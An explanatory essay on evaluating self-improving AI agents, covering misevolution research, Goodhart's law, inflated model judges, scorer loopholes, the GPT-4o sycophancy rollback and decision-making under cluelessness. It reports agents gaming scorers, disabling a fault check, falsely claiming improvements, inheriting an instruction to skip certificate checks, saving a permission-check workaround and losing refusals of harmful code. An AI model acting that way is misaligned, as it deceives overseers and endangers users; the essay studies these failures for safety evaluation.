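Shao, Ren and colleagues (2025), in *Your Agent May Misevolve*, use the word "misevolution" for self-improvement that leads to harmful behaviour nobody intended. They tested four routes of change and report problems on all of them:

- **Weights:** Every model they tested became less safe after training on data it had generated itself. In one run of 200 training steps, safety declined gradually.
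- **Memory:** Agents became more willing to follow harmful requests, or copied past actions that had earned good feedback in different circumstances.
- **Tools:** Agents created and reused tools with possible security holes in over 76% of cases, and failed to reject malicious tools from outside nearly 93% of the time.
- **Workflow:** Safety also declined when a program searched for a better order of steps.

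Shao and colleagues had a coding agent built on Qwen3-Coder-480B work through ordinary programming tasks three times and write down strategies that had helped. They then asked it to write harmful code, with and without access to those strategies. It refused 99.4% of requests without the strategies and 54.4% with them. The share of requests for which it produced working harmful code rose from 0.6% to 20.6%. With the strategies, it neither refused nor produced working code for the remaining 25%.

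The agent's weights were the same throughout, so the strategies must have caused the fall. The comparison doesn't show whether the advice itself was bad or whether any long text about solving coding tasks would have had a similar effect. The difference matters because a company could edit bad advice, but a coding agent can hardly avoid reading about code.

In another memory test, which resembles the refund habit, the researchers gave agents records of past actions and customer ratings. Refunds had earned high ratings in these records, and some agents then offered refunds that nobody had asked for. In a medical case, an agent that had earned good feedback for calming people down told a user with a gunshot wound to breathe deeply. Leading models of the time chose such actions in more than 60% of cases. The researchers wrote most of these records themselves, so the percentage does not measure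 how often an agent would build up such a memory on its own.

*Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, February 2026), a follow-up from the same laboratory, repeated this second test with 11 newer models and 40 cases from sales, customer service, medicine and finance. In customer service, ten of the models acted unsafely in 90–100% of cases with the memories, compared with 0–10% without them. The eleventh, Claude Sonnet 4.5, never acted unsafely in any area. Each area had few cases, and most models already did badly in sales without memories, so the customer-service result is the clearest.

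Telling the agents to be careful had mixed effects. In customer service, ten models still acted unsafely in at least 70% of cases. The warning worked better for some models when they downloaded code. It cut the share of tests in which Claude Sonnet 4.5 adopted malicious code from 86% to 3%, but Kimi K2's share only fell from 88% to 87%. Claude Sonnet 4.5 had a perfect record with memories, so an agent that is safe when it changes in one way may be unsafe when it changes in another.

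The follow-up did not repeat the test of refusing harmful code, so it does not provide evidence for or against the fall from 99.4% to 54.4%. SEABench, a 2026 study described by Pu and colleagues, also found that an agent's changes to itself can make it less safe. It compared personal assistants that change themselves with assistants that don't, and traced some safety and privacy failures to changes that had been useful when the assistant made them.

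Later versions can also inherit caution. Liu and colleagues let agents spend 48 hours on Moltbook, a social network for AI agents, and rewrite the file that holds their basic instructions. They then gave one agent's rewritten file to agents built on four different models and tested each with 30 attacks that hid instructions in web pages. Fewer attacks succeeded on each model with the rewritten file. The number fell from 16 to 10 for the most vulnerable model, but by only one for two of the others. Security was a common topic on Moltbook, which may explain why the agents became more careful.

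Later versions of an agent can inherit a flaw and keep it after its original cause is gone. Pu and colleagues describe an experiment in which Roesner and Kohno gave a hyperagent coding tasks involving websites whose security certificates no independent authority had signed. The hyperagent added a standing instruction to skip certificate checks, which protect users from fake sites. Its successors inherited the instruction and wrote insecure code for ordinary tasks, even after further rounds of self-improvement on clean tasks. Skipping the checks presumably did not lower their scores on the clean tasks, so they had no reason to remove the instruction.

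Flaws can also spread from one part of an agent to another. *Evolutionary Safety of Recursive Self-Improving AI* (Gong, Bi and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a coding agent that finds a way around a permission check and saves the workaround as a reusable skill. A model that later trains on records of the agent's work may learn the same workaround. Deleting the skill would then not remove it from the model's weights. Rollback, which means restoring the version from before a change, removes such a flaw only if the company also finds everything that the agent derived from it.

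Several descendants can share a flaw without having inherited it, as Gong and colleagues point out. They may share a language model that tends to make this mistake anyway. A paired continuation can help distinguish these explanations. The evaluator takes two copies of the ancestor, removes the suspect instruction from one, and lets both keep changing with the same tasks and budget. If only the descendants of the unaltered copy skip the certificate checks, the instruction is probably the cause. If both sets skip them, deleting the instruction won't be enough to fix the flaw.

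## How the measure is gamed and what it misses

An inherited flaw such as the skipped certificate checks can survive if it doesn't lower the agent's score. A flaw that raises the score is more dangerous, because an agent that keeps whatever scores well will select for the flaw.

Resolved cases, race times and benchmark scores are proxies, measurable quantities that an evaluator uses in place of the one that matters. In 1975 the British economist Charles Goodhart, writing about monetary policy, observed that a statistical regularity tends to collapse once people rely on it for control. Goodhart's law now usually means that a measure stops being a good one when it becomes a target.

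### Four mechanisms behind Goodhart's law

Goodhart's law doesn't explain why a proxy fails, but *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (David Manheim and Scott Garrabrant, 2018) distinguishes four mechanisms.

In the regressional mechanism, luck makes the best of many candidates look better than it is. Chen, Zhu and Zheng (2026), in *Auditing the Product, Not the Recursion*, calculate the effect on a self-improving agent that tests 99 useless changes and keeps each one that beats the highest score so far. If the noise in the scores is independent from test to test, the agent will keep about four changes on average, and its log will show its score rising by about 2.5 standard deviations of that noise, even though the agent has not improved.

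Other proxies work only within an ordinary range. Among runners who cover 20 to 60 kilometres a week, those who run more are usually faster. A runner who builds up to 200 kilometres to get faster is outside the range where anyone observed the pattern, and she will probably get injured. Manheim and Garrabrant call this mechanism extremal. Self-improvement is prone to it because an agent that keeps pushing a score upwards will eventually behave in ways that nobody had seen when they chose the score.

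In the causal mechanism, the agent raises the proxy in a way that does not advance the goal. Customers often write "thank you" when the support agent has solved their problem. If the agent asks for thanks at the end of every conversation, it will receive more thanks without solving more problems, much as the heart drugs suppressed extra beats without preventing deaths.

The adversarial mechanism requires someone whose aims differ from the company's, such as the customers who exploit the refund habit with false complaints. The agent can also be this adversary if it pursues the score instead of the company's aim, for example by marking a case as resolved while the customer is still typing.

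The right remedy depends on what makes the score misleading. Testing on more cases reduces the effect of luck, but the agent that begs for thanks would score well no matter how many cases were used.

### A score that rises while the agent gets worse

A proxy can also mislead an evaluator when luck plays no part and nobody is trying to exploit the proxy. In *The Self-Improvement Problem*, Moser, Frolov and colleagues (2026) prove this for an evaluator with a time limit. An agent faces 2*k* tasks, and its true score is the number it gets right, however long it takes. The evaluator stops each task after *T* steps and counts only the correct answers she has by then.

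Their Proposition 2 constructs a series of versions numbered 0 to *k*. Version *i* treats the tasks in three ways:

- it answers the first *i* tasks correctly and immediately;
- it gets the last *i* tasks wrong;
- it answers the 2*k* − 2*i* tasks in between correctly, but only after the time limit.

The evaluator counts only the fast correct answers, while the true score includes the slow ones too:

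$$\text{time-limited score}=i$$

$$\text{true score}=i+(2k-2i)=2k-i$$

With six tasks, *k* is 3 and the series runs as follows.

| Version | Fast and correct | Slow and correct | Wrong | Time-limited score | True score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 6 | 0 | 0 | 6 |
| 1 | 1 | 4 | 1 | 1 | 5 |
| 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 4 |
| 3 | 3 | 0 | 3 | 3 | 3 |

Each update speeds up one task the agent solved slowly and makes it fail another that it also solved slowly. The evaluator notices only the speedup, because slow answers already counted as failures. She therefore accepts every update, and over the series the time-limited score rises from 0 to *k* while the true score falls from 2*k* to *k*.

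The proof shows that such a series exists but doesn't show that agents often produce one. Still, the trade it describes is ordinary, and an agent makes it when it skips slow, careful work to answer faster. The time limit can also be a date, such as the end of a trial. If each change to the support agent gains 5 cases a month during a six-month trial and loses 10 a month afterwards, the company will accept every change and end up with a much worse agent.

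Moser and colleagues recommend using a fixed limit in each round, for speed, and occasionally re-evaluating with a larger one. In the example, a limit long enough for the slow answers gives version 0 a score of 6 and version 3 a score of 3. The evaluator has to retest both versions with the larger limit. Version 3 scores 3 under either limit, so retesting it alone would not reveal the loss. The same example can be constructed for any value of *T*, so a larger limit can still miss the loss of answers that take longer than it allows. How far the true score could fall if the agent adapted to the re-evaluation schedule is an open question.

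### Judges that accept convincing errors

When no answer key exists, a self-improving system often uses a language model as its judge. Zhou (2026), in *More Convincing, Not More Correct*, tested what happens when a model trains on its own verdicts. A Qwen3 model with 4 billion parameters wrote four answers to each of 128 school mathematics questions and judged them without seeing the correct answers. It then trained to write more answers like those it had accepted and fewer like those it had rejected. Zhou checked the results against a hidden answer key.

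On 1,319 test questions, the judge's pass rate rose from 0.72 to 0.94, while the share of correct answers stayed at about 0.20. In a control experiment, Zhou based the reward on whether answers were correct instead of whether the judge approved them. Accuracy rose by about 3 points, and the judge's pass rate did not rise relative to accuracy. The inflated pass rate therefore came from training on the judge's verdicts.

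Let *a* be the share of correct answers, *f* the share of wrong answers the judge accepts and *m* the share of correct answers it rejects. The gap between the pass rate and the truth is

$$\text{gap}=(1-a)f-a\,m$$

Since *f* can't exceed 1, the gap can't exceed 1 − *a*. A model that is right 20% of the time can have a gap as large as 0.80, but one that is right 84% of the time can have a gap of at most 0.16. Zhou left room for a large gap by having the model answer without reasoning first, which kept its accuracy low. When the model could reason, its accuracy was 0.84 and the gap was only 0.09. A Gemma model showed the effect in only three of five runs. The headline figures are best read as a warning about agents working near the limit of their ability, where most of their answers are wrong.

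The effect can occur without training. Zhou had a small model write 16 programs for each of 120 coding problems, then used the same model as a judge and picked the programs it preferred. The gap between the judge's approval and the programs' real success rate grew from 0.20 with one candidate to 0.59 with 16, while the real success rate rose only from 27% to 29%. An agent that generates many changes to itself and keeps the one its judge prefers does much the same thing.

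In *When Do Agent Loops Mistake Stagnation for Progress?*, Park and Choi (2026) studied an agent that repeatedly edited a website to attract more sign-ups. Simulated users responded to features such as page size and the number of steps, and the agent could not access the simulator. Three kinds of evaluator decided which edits to keep. One accepted the agent's own report, another was a stronger language model that read all the files and edits, and the third counted the simulated sign-ups.

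The agent claimed an improvement in all 54 rounds, but 56% of its edits had no effect or made things worse.

| Evaluator | Accepted edits that did harm | Real improvements rejected | Sign-ups at the end |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent's own report | 56% | 0% | 77 |
| Stronger model | 44% | 38% | 87 |
| Simulated sign-ups | 0% | 0% | 113 |

The zeros in the last row are true by definition, because the sign-up count was also the ground truth. All three versions of the site ended above their starting point of 33 because the agent found the large improvements early. Its later edits followed sensible-sounding advice, such as adding a customer testimonial, but several drove users away. The agent that accepted its own reports finished 19% below the best site it had built.

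The stronger model made no mistakes on a second task, where it could check success by reading the files, so carelessness alone doesn't explain its errors on the first. In that task, nothing in the files showed how users would respond. The experiment was a pilot with three runs per evaluator and a single agent model, so the percentages are rough. The contrast between the two tasks is more informative, because it suggests that a better judge can't make up for missing evidence.

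### Loopholes in the scorer

*Infinity Machine* (Ganesan, 2026) describes a research agent that gamed scoring programs it could not edit. The agent searches for better solutions to problems in mathematics, machine learning and astronomy, starting each attempt from an earlier solution. One task was to build the smallest neural network that could add ten-digit numbers. In under three minutes, the agent reported a network with a single adjustable number. It had moved four other numbers into the program as fixed constants, which the scorer did not count. A stricter count gave five, which was still a good result.

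In a search for planets in telescope data, the scorer limited the credit for some kinds of signal but not for events seen only once or twice. In one attempt, the agent wrote in its notebook that it could get extra credit from these events, then submitted 240 seen once and 39 seen twice.

Ganesan counts four such incidents, most of them within one round of the scorer's first use. Of 104 recorded attempts, 39 beat the solution they started from, but 8 of those 39, about one in five, owed their gain wholly or partly to a scorer flaw that Ganesan later fixed. In two of the four incidents, the agent had described the loophole in its own notes before Ganesan noticed it in the scores. Reading the notes takes little effort, but it helps only while agents write such things down.

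An agent with access to the scorer can game the measure more directly. The Darwin Gödel Machine paper reports a case in which an agent raised its score by disabling a check for a fault instead of fixing the fault.

Nobody knows how common these problems are. Chen and colleagues examined 114 studies of systems that improve themselves. In 24, the researchers reported that gains on the score guiding the system carried over only partly, or not at all, to a separate check. But of the 90 studies that describe their own system as recursively self-improving, 64 don't report results in a way that would show such a difference. One of the clearer cases is a robot whose skill changes kept passing their tests for 123 rounds, although it never completed its target task. The test drew a spherical boundary around the target, and the robot had learned to stop exactly on that boundary.

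### The GPT-4o update

Human approval can also mislead an evaluator. In April 2025 OpenAI released an update that made GPT-4o, then the model behind ChatGPT, far too eager to please. This was not self-improvement, because OpenAI made the change rather than the model, but the decision to accept it was the same kind of decision as whether to accept an agent's change to itself.

OpenAI explained the decision in *Expanding on What We Missed with Sycophancy*, published that May. The update added a training reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. Before release, OpenAI's offline tests generally looked good, and a small group of users who tried the model seemed to like it, but some expert testers said its behaviour felt slightly off. None of the release tests measured flattery, and OpenAI released the update based on the users' approval.

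According to OpenAI, the new model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive actions. OpenAI completed the release on 25 April, changed the model's standing instructions on 27 April to limit the damage, and on 28 April began a rollback that took about a day. The company said releasing the update was a mistake and promised to block future releases over such concerns even when user trials look good.

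A thumbs-up records how someone feels about a reply before they have acted on it. OpenAI suggested that the ratings had weakened another part of the training reward that had kept flattery in check. It also thought that several changes that had each looked beneficial alone might have caused the problem together. These were early assessments by the company responsible, and it did not publish an experiment that separated the causes. If the second explanation is right, testing every change alone would not have been enough. Rolling back to the old model could not undo anything that users had already done on the new one's advice.

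### Attributes missing from the objective

A score can be accurate about everything it covers and still lead to harm through what it omits. Simon Zhuang and Dylan Hadfield-Menell analysed this problem in *Consequences of Misaligned AI* in 2020. In their model, a person cares about several attributes of the world, but the agent's objective includes only some of them. They prove that optimizing any such objective can make the person's overall situation arbitrarily bad. The result depends on four conditions:

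- more of each attribute is better for the person;
- the attributes compete for limited resources, so reducing an omitted one frees resources for the others;
- the agent keeps optimizing indefinitely;
- the omitted attributes can fall so far that no possible gain in the others makes up for the loss.

Suppose the support agent divides 100 units of computing time between resolving cases, *x*, and protecting customers' privacy, *y*. The total value to the company and its customers is

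$$V=\sqrt{x}+\sqrt{y},\qquad x+y=100$$

The agent begins with 20 units of time on cases and 80 on privacy, for a value of 13.4. If its objective counts only resolved cases, each change moves time from privacy to cases. The value rises to 14.1 at an even split, then falls to 10 when no time is left for privacy. An evaluator who checked only the early changes would conclude that the objective worked well.

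The loss in this example is limited because the time spent on privacy can't fall below zero and the formula gives zero time a modest penalty. A real agent with no privacy protection might leak every customer's records, and the harm could be much larger than any gain from resolving cases.

Real agents often don't meet the theorem's other conditions either. An agent that wastes half its computing time can improve at both tasks by wasting less, and a company may stop after a few changes. The theorem therefore better describes what happens after the easy improvements run out. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell also show two ways to do better. The agent can leave the omitted attributes as they are, which resembles the penalties for side effects discussed with baselines, or the person can keep revising the objective as the agent works. Leaving an attribute alone requires a way to detect changes in it,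 even if nobody has decided what it is worth.

### When the metric becomes the value

People can respond to a metric by changing what they care about. The philosopher C. Thi Nguyen calls this value capture in a 2024 paper of that name. A person whose values are rich and hard to state enters a setting that offers a simplified version of them, usually a number, and the number comes to dominate her decisions. Step counters and university rankings are typical examples.

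Suppose the runner started running for her health and to spend time outdoors with friends. She buys a watch that scores each run, and within a year she turns down slow runs with friends because they lower her average. Under Goodhart's law, she could still notice that a rising score wasn't giving her what she wanted, but after value capture she wants the score itself. If she judges the year by her new values, she will call it a success, just as a runner who joins the squad may approve of joining.

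Nguyen attributes the appeal of such numbers to large institutions' need for measures that mean the same thing to everyone. Institutions get these measures by leaving out whatever depends on context or takes experience to recognize, which may be what a particular person valued. He doesn't object to every simple goal. Players of a game adopt one for an evening and drop it afterwards, and the runner could treat her watch the same way. It would help if, before buying it, she wrote down why she runs, so that she could later judge the change by those reasons too.

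### The case for measuring anyway

A defender of metrics can reply that having no score is worse. Someone would still have to decide whether a change helped, and their mistakes would be harder to detect because they would leave no record. In 2000 William Grove and colleagues reviewed 136 studies, mostly in medicine and psychology, that compared experts' predictions with those of mechanical rules. The rules were about 10% more accurate on average, and the experts did substantially better in only 6 to 16% of the studies, depending on the analysis.

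Unmeasured judgement can also hide bias. In experiments that Eric Uhlmann and Geoffrey Cohen published in 2005, people choosing between a man and a woman for police chief tended to decide that whichever qualifications the man had were the ones that mattered. The bias disappeared when they had to commit to criteria before learning who the applicants were. An evaluator who already likes a change to her agent could shift her standards in the same way.

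This is a strong argument for stating the criteria in advance, but a weaker one for relying on the score alone, because the cases in Grove's review generally couldn't adapt to the rule. A patient's illness doesn't change in response to the formula that predicts it, whereas a self-improving agent changes in whatever way its acceptance rule rewards. In *Transparency Is Surveillance*, Nguyen accepts that public measures can guard against bias and corruption, but objects that they also stop experts from acting on things that only experts can recognize. A company could let its staff overrule a score as long as they record their reasons, which would make their judgement open to checking too.

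### An evaluator the agent cannot edit

The most basic safeguard is to put the scoring program where the agent cannot change it. Ganesan's system keeps its scorers, hidden data and spending limits in a protected part of the software, and it runs each attempt in an isolated environment. This would stop an agent from disabling a check, but it did not prevent any of the four incidents, because the agent only had to find out what the scorer rewarded.

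A protected scorer can also contain its designer's mistakes. In one of Ganesan's automated runs, one agent wrote the scoring program, another tried to trick it, and the system tested the program on cases with known answers. The program passed every check even though it gave better solutions lower scores. The checks tested whether it accepted valid solutions and rejected invalid ones, but not whether it ranked valid solutions correctly.

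Moser and colleagues prove that every evaluator has some weakness if programs can run for any length of time. For example, an old version might fail at a task, while the new version first runs the evaluator on itself, then fails the task if the evaluator would accept it and succeeds otherwise. The evaluator must therefore either accept a useless change or reject a real improvement. A time limit prevents this because the new version can't finish running the evaluator in time, but the guarantee then covers only the time-limited score.

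Hiding the evaluator's code makes it harder for an agent to build such a program. But it doesn't make the evaluator more accurate, and an agent can still learn by seeing which of its changes survive. The theorem does not apply to an evaluator that can consult a person, though people's approval has its own weaknesses, as the GPT-4o case shows.

### Reserved tests and several measures

Reserved tasks, which play no part in choosing changes, protect against luck in selection, but many studies don't use them. Of the 90 studies that Chen and colleagues examined most closely, 60% reported results on reserved tasks. The true figure may be lower, because a language model did much of the initial classification of the studies, and the figure was 45% in a sample that people checked by hand.

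New tasks are not enough if the grader makes the same mistakes as before. Let *b* be the amount by which the judge that guides the agent overrates a version, and λ the degree to which the grader on the reserved tasks shares this bias. (This λ has nothing to do with the harm weight.) Chen and colleagues show that, if the grader's other errors average out,

$$\text{expected measured gain}-\text{expected true gain}=\lambda\,E\left[b(\text{final})-b(\text{initial})\right]$$

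Suppose the support agent's real gain is 2 points, but its new, more confident tone leads the judge to overrate it by 10 points more than it overrated the old version. If the company uses the same judge on reserved cases, λ is 1 and the measured gain is 12 points. If it uses a grader that shares half the bias, λ is 0.5 and the measured gain is 7 points.

Combining several measures helps when they have different weaknesses. Zhou used judges from three model families and accepted an answer only if all three did, but they still accepted 55% of the trained model's wrong answers in one run and 65% on average across three runs. When Zhou trained a model to satisfy all three judges, it learned to produce wrong answers that they all accepted, and a fourth judge not used in training also accepted wrong answers more often.

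Changing what the judge did worked much better than adding judges. When the judge was told to recompute the answer, it still accepted 72% of wrong answers. When it had to write down its own answer before using the one it was judging, it accepted 1%. Using a blind version of this method as the training reward stopped the inflation but did not make the model better at mathematics. The method requires a judge that can solve the problem and an answer it can match exactly, so it would be hard to apply to a customer's complaint. On coding problems, it made a weak judge slightly worse.

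Park and Choi's website shows the value of measures that draw on different evidence. The agent removed the step in which users confirm their email address. Sign-ups rose, so the evaluator that relied on the sign-up count approved. The language model rejected a change of this kind because it would bring in unverified accounts, a reasonable objection based on something the count does not measure. The model was wrong about many other edits, so a company should not let it decide alone, but could have a person examine any change on which the two evaluators disagree. Before the GPT-4o release, OpenAI had a similar conflict between its testers' judgments and the results of its user trials, and it went with the trial results.

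### Evaluators that evolve with the agent

A fixed test loses its value as agents learn to pass it, because good and better versions both pass. Iacob, Jovanović and colleagues built the Red Queen Gödel Machine, which improves its evaluators along with its agents.

If the evaluator changed constantly, a rising score might only mean that the standard had fallen. The system therefore keeps each evaluator fixed between checkpoints. At a checkpoint, the current evaluator and its challengers judge a fixed set of examples with known answers. A challenger replaces the current evaluator only if a conservative estimate of the challenger's accuracy is higher than the current evaluator's. The system then deletes every score the old evaluator gave and retests agents, because scores from different evaluators are not comparable. The gap between checkpoints doubles each time, which keeps retesting from growing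 out of proportion.

In one experiment, agents wrote research papers and a panel of four automated reviewers judged them. The panel accepted 38.8% of papers from an agent with evolving evaluators, compared with 21.8% from one with a fixed evaluator and a similar budget. One of the four reviewers came from the self-improving system itself, but the gap is about as large without it (42.0% to 25.7%). Automated reviewers can't show whether the papers were better or just more convincing to language models. In mathematics, Chen and colleagues note that the evolved agent's lead over a human-designed system disappears when the self-improving system's own grader is excluded (4.03 points to 4.08).

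Evolving evaluators can correct a known bias. The original reviewers accepted AI-written papers up to 1.91 times as readily as human-written ones, so the system rewarded new reviewers for rejecting AI-written papers that their predecessors had accepted. The known answers kept the new reviewers from rejecting every paper.

Iacob and colleagues acknowledge that those answers also limit what the evaluators can learn to measure. For the support agent, the fixed examples might be past complaints that staff had investigated. Before month 7, these examples would include no false complaints of the new kind, so an evaluator that could detect the trick would have no advantage over one that couldn't. Someone at the company would first have to notice the trick and add examples of it.

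## Deciding when the long-run balance is uncertain

The company has to decide about the refund habit before anyone has noticed a false complaint. It can forecast some late effects, but no one can forecast others. For example, a customer who gets a quick refund spends ten minutes less on the phone, so she leaves home earlier and may meet someone she would otherwise have missed. If they have a child, everything that child does is partly an effect of a line in the agent's instructions.

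### Effects nobody can foresee

In *Consequentialism and Cluelessness* (2000), the philosopher James Lenman argued that such effects undermine any attempt to judge acts by their consequences. In one of his examples, a bandit in ancient Germany spares a pregnant woman on a whim, and she turns out to be an ancestor of Adolf Hitler. MIT OpenCourseWare's *Notes on Lenman* summarizes the argument as follows. Acts that affect who will be born usually have enormous and unpredictable consequences. Many important acts are of this kind, and a very large number of trivial acts help bring them about. The consequences we can foresee are therefore a tiny part of the total. Philosophers call this predicament cluelessness, which means having no adequate basis for judging whether an act's total long-run effects are good or bad.

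Some philosophers have replied that effects fade with time. In *Cluelessness*, Greaves (2016) finds this implausible. If she stops to help an old lady across the road, both of them will go on to delay other people by a few seconds throughout the day. Some of those people will conceive a child that day, and a delay of seconds will almost certainly change which child they conceive. The number of people whose existence depends on her decision then grows with each generation.

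Nor do the effects reliably cancel out. Suppose an act has *n* independent effects, each of which adds or subtracts one unit with equal probability. For large *n*, the average size of the total, ignoring its sign, is

$$E\,|S_n|\approx\sqrt{\frac{2n}{\pi}}$$

With a million effects, the total is typically about 800 units from zero, far more than the value of helping one person across a road. Greaves concludes that we can never be much more than 50% confident that one act will turn out better than another.

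Uncertainty about the long-run balance matters less than it seems to, because a decision can be based on expected value, the probability-weighted average of the possible outcomes, rather than on how things turn out. For every story in which helping an old lady leads to a murderous dictator in the 22nd century, there is an equally plausible one in which walking past her does. If the two stories are equally probable, they don't affect the difference in expected value between helping her and walking past, so the choice depends on the visible benefit.

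Lenman objects that this reasoning relies on the principle of indifference, which gives equal probabilities to possibilities that the evidence does not distinguish. The principle can produce contradictions. Someone who knows nothing about a book's colour could give "red" a probability of one half, since the book is either red or not, or one tenth, since it could be any of ten colours. Greaves replies that this refutes only an unrestricted version of the principle. Doctors rely on something like the principle whenever they estimate from a trial how likely a drug is to help, and the paired stories about the old lady match exactly, unlike the colours. *The Cluelessness Objection Revisited* denies that anyone can separate the harmless cases from the troubling ones as Greaves does.

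Lenman also imagines a commander choosing between two plans for the D-Day landings who knows only that one of them will lead to a dog's broken leg. If the commander really has no other information, sparing the dog is a good reason to choose the other plan, even though it seems absurd for a dog to settle such an important choice. *The Cluelessness Objection* likewise uses expected value to defend saving lives now. An evaluator can therefore leave chance meetings and unborn children out of her total, as long as she has no reason to think they make one option better.

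### Reasons that pull in different directions

Greaves thinks cluelessness is a real problem when there are reasons to expect large indirect benefits, other reasons to expect large indirect harms, and no clear way to weigh them. For example, charities that give out mosquito nets save children's lives. This probably makes the population larger for a time, although lower child mortality may also lead parents to have fewer children. People disagree about whether a larger population would be good. Outside funding might also weaken the pressure on governments to provide health care. These arguments are not symmetrical, so the principle of indifference gives no reason to assume they cancel out.

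The support agent could face a similar problem. Suppose it finds a way to improve itself faster, and the company is confident that this will gain 300 cases over two years. After that, later versions might solve problems that staff never could, or they might change too fast for staff to check. To keep the sums simple, suppose the later effect is either a gain or a loss of 2,000 cases, and *p* is the probability of a loss. The expected value is

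$$300+2000(1-p)-2000p=2300-4000p$$

The change is worth making if *p* is below 0.575.

An evaluator can use her best guess. With *p* at 0.5 the expected value is +300, and with *p* at 0.6 it is −100. The objection is that she has no good reason to pick one figure over the other, so the result depends on an arbitrary number. Greaves allows that using best guesses may be right after all. People choose careers and governments set taxes with similarly conflicting reasons, and few are paralysed. That seems right as far as it goes. Someone has to choose, and the company at least knows it is betting on whether *p* is below 0.575, but its choice is no better supported than the guess.

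The alternative is to admit to a range of probabilities. If every value of *p* from 0.4 to 0.7 is compatible with the evidence, the expected value lies anywhere between +700 and −500. A common rule for such cases, called maximality, permits any option unless another has a higher expected value at every probability in the range. Here it permits both making the change and refusing it. Mogensen (2020), in *Maximal Cluelessness*, argues that many of the rankings that effective altruists have proposed are in tension with this rule. (Effective altruists try to do as much good as possible with the resources they have.)

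An obvious objection to maximality is that it gives little guidance. Greaves adds that it treats cluelessness like a tie between two equally good options. In a real tie, a bonus of ten cases for one option would decide the company's choice, but the same bonus makes no difference when the range runs from +700 to −500. She prefers to say that it is indeterminate whether each option is permissible. This describes the discomfort better but doesn't help the company decide.

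An essay competition in August 2026 produced more objections (Aldred and Tremlett, 2026, *Results*). The winner, Elliott Thornley, pointed out that maximality can permit options that are not the best at any probability. Suppose the company could also make the change for half its customers, which would have half the effect and be worse by a further 50 cases. Maximality permits this half change because it is better than the full change when *p* is 0.7 and better than no change when *p* is 0.4. But at every probability, either the full change or no change is better than the half change, and tossing a coin between those two would be better by 50 cases on average.

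Magnus Vinding, who shared second place, objected that tiny revisions can reverse the verdict. If *p* could be anything from 0.4 to 0.57, maximality requires the change, but raising the upper limit to 0.58 makes refusal permissible too. He suggested measuring how strongly the evidence favours an option, for instance by dividing the gap between the midpoints of two options' ranges by half the sum of their widths. For the range from −500 to +700 compared with making no change, this gives 100/600, or about 0.17, which is weak support. Jesse Clifton, one of the judges, doubted that anyone can set the limits of the range clearly enough to calculate this. The judges awarded the prizes but said that the essays had not significantly changed their minds.

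### Setting aside what nobody can judge

*Bracketing Cluelessness* (Kollin, Clifton and colleagues, 2025) proposes that decision makers ignore the effects they are clueless about and choose based on the rest. Its example, taken from Mogensen, is a donor who can either fund mosquito nets or grant wishes to critically ill children.

| | Child at risk of malaria | Ill child with a wish | Future people if resources run out | Future people if they don't |
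|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nets | 10 | 0 | −100 | 50 |
| Wishes | 0 | 1 | −100 | 50 |

The probability that resources run out is 0.3 if she grants wishes and between 0.3 and 0.8 if she buys nets. Granting wishes has an expected value of 6, and buying nets has one between −60 and 15, so maximality permits either. Under bracketing, she sets aside the effects on future people, so buying nets is better, with a value of 10 compared with 1 for granting wishes.

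The donor's choice can depend on how she brackets. In the bottom-up version, she sets aside each person for whom she can't tell which option is better. Suppose option B gives 20 units to either Bo or Cy, nobody has any idea which, and option A gives 10 to the other one and 1 to Ann. The donor sets Bo and Cy aside and picks A because it is better for Ann, although B is certain to produce 20 units in total and A only 11. Kollin and colleagues therefore prefer a top-down version, in which she looks for the largest groups of people for whom one option is clearly at least as good. B is clearly better for all three people as a group, so she picks B.

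The main objection to both versions is that they can produce circular rankings of options. Suppose there are three possible versions of the support agent, and nobody knows how likely demand is to grow.

| Version | Today's customers | Future customers if demand grows | Future customers if it falls |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2 | 2 | 10 |
| B | 1 | 20 | 2 |
| C | 0 | 10 | 20 |

It is unclear whether A or B is better for future customers, so A beats B because it is better for today's customers. B beats C for the same reason. But compared with A, C helps future customers more than it hurts today's customers, whatever happens to demand, so C beats A. An agent that compared versions in pairs could switch from C to B to A and back to C, with a small loss at each switch.

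Kollin and colleagues answer that the agent should judge whole plans instead of single switches, and should rule out any plan with a clearly worse step before it brackets, or sets aside, any effects. This prevents the pointless losses, but they are not confident that it is the best solution, and they suspect problems in cases where more information would change which effects the agent brackets.

That doubt is serious for anyone measuring net impact, because an evaluator who may ignore whatever she can't judge has less reason to investigate it. A company that had never thought about how customers would respond could report the refund habit as a gain of 1,440 cases. Bracketing is more defensible once research has stopped producing answers, but even then it may not settle much. Anthony DiGiovanni, who helped write the proposal and judged the competition, is pessimistic about this because buying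 nets seems good for some people in the far future and bad for others, and the balance between them is again unclear.

### Keeping options open

Someone who can't tell whether a change will do harm can favour changes that she can undo. *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility* (Arrow and Fisher, 1974) and *Investment decisions under uncertainty* (Henry, 1974) formalised this idea in economics. Henry's example was a ring road around Paris that would destroy public forest. A planner who replaces uncertain future benefits with their averages will build such roads too often, even if she doesn't mind risk, because she ignores the chance to learn more before destroying the forest.

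Quasi-option value is the OECD's term for the value of the information gained by delaying an irreversible step. It arises only when the outcome is uncertain and the decision maker can learn more by waiting.

Suppose the support agent could work faster by permanently deleting customers' old messages. This would gain 30 cases a month for 24 months. There is a 50% chance that a court will later demand the messages, in which case the deletion does harm worth 1,200 cases. The company will know in six months. The expected values are

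$$\text{delete now}=24\times 30-0.5\times 1200=+120$$

$$\text{wait, then delete if safe}=0.5\times 18\times 30=+270$$

Waiting six months is better than deleting now by 150 cases, even though deleting now has a positive expected value. If the company learned nothing in those six months, deleting afterwards would be worth 540 − 600 = −60 cases, so it would keep the messages. The entire expected value of waiting, 270 cases, therefore comes from the information.

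According to *The Irreversibility Effect Revisited*, the effect can fail for people who are very reluctant to trade benefits in one period for benefits in another. Hanemann (1985) also points out in *Quasi-Option Value* that Arrow and Fisher assumed information arrives with time whether or not anyone acts. The court's decision will arrive that way, but if the company only waits, no customer will find the trick, and after six months the company will know no more about the refund habit than it did before. When information comes only from acting, the argument for keeping options open favours a small trial over waiting.

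It also matters whether a rollback really undoes the effects. Suppose the company drops the refund habit at the end of month 8. By then it has gained 480 cases and suffered harm worth 180, a net gain of 300. If a share φ of the monthly harm continues until month 24 because customers keep sending false complaints, the total is

$$300-16\times 90\,\varphi=300-1440\,\varphi$$

| Decision | Harm that continues after month 8 | 24-month total |
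|---|---|---|
| Roll back | None | +300 |
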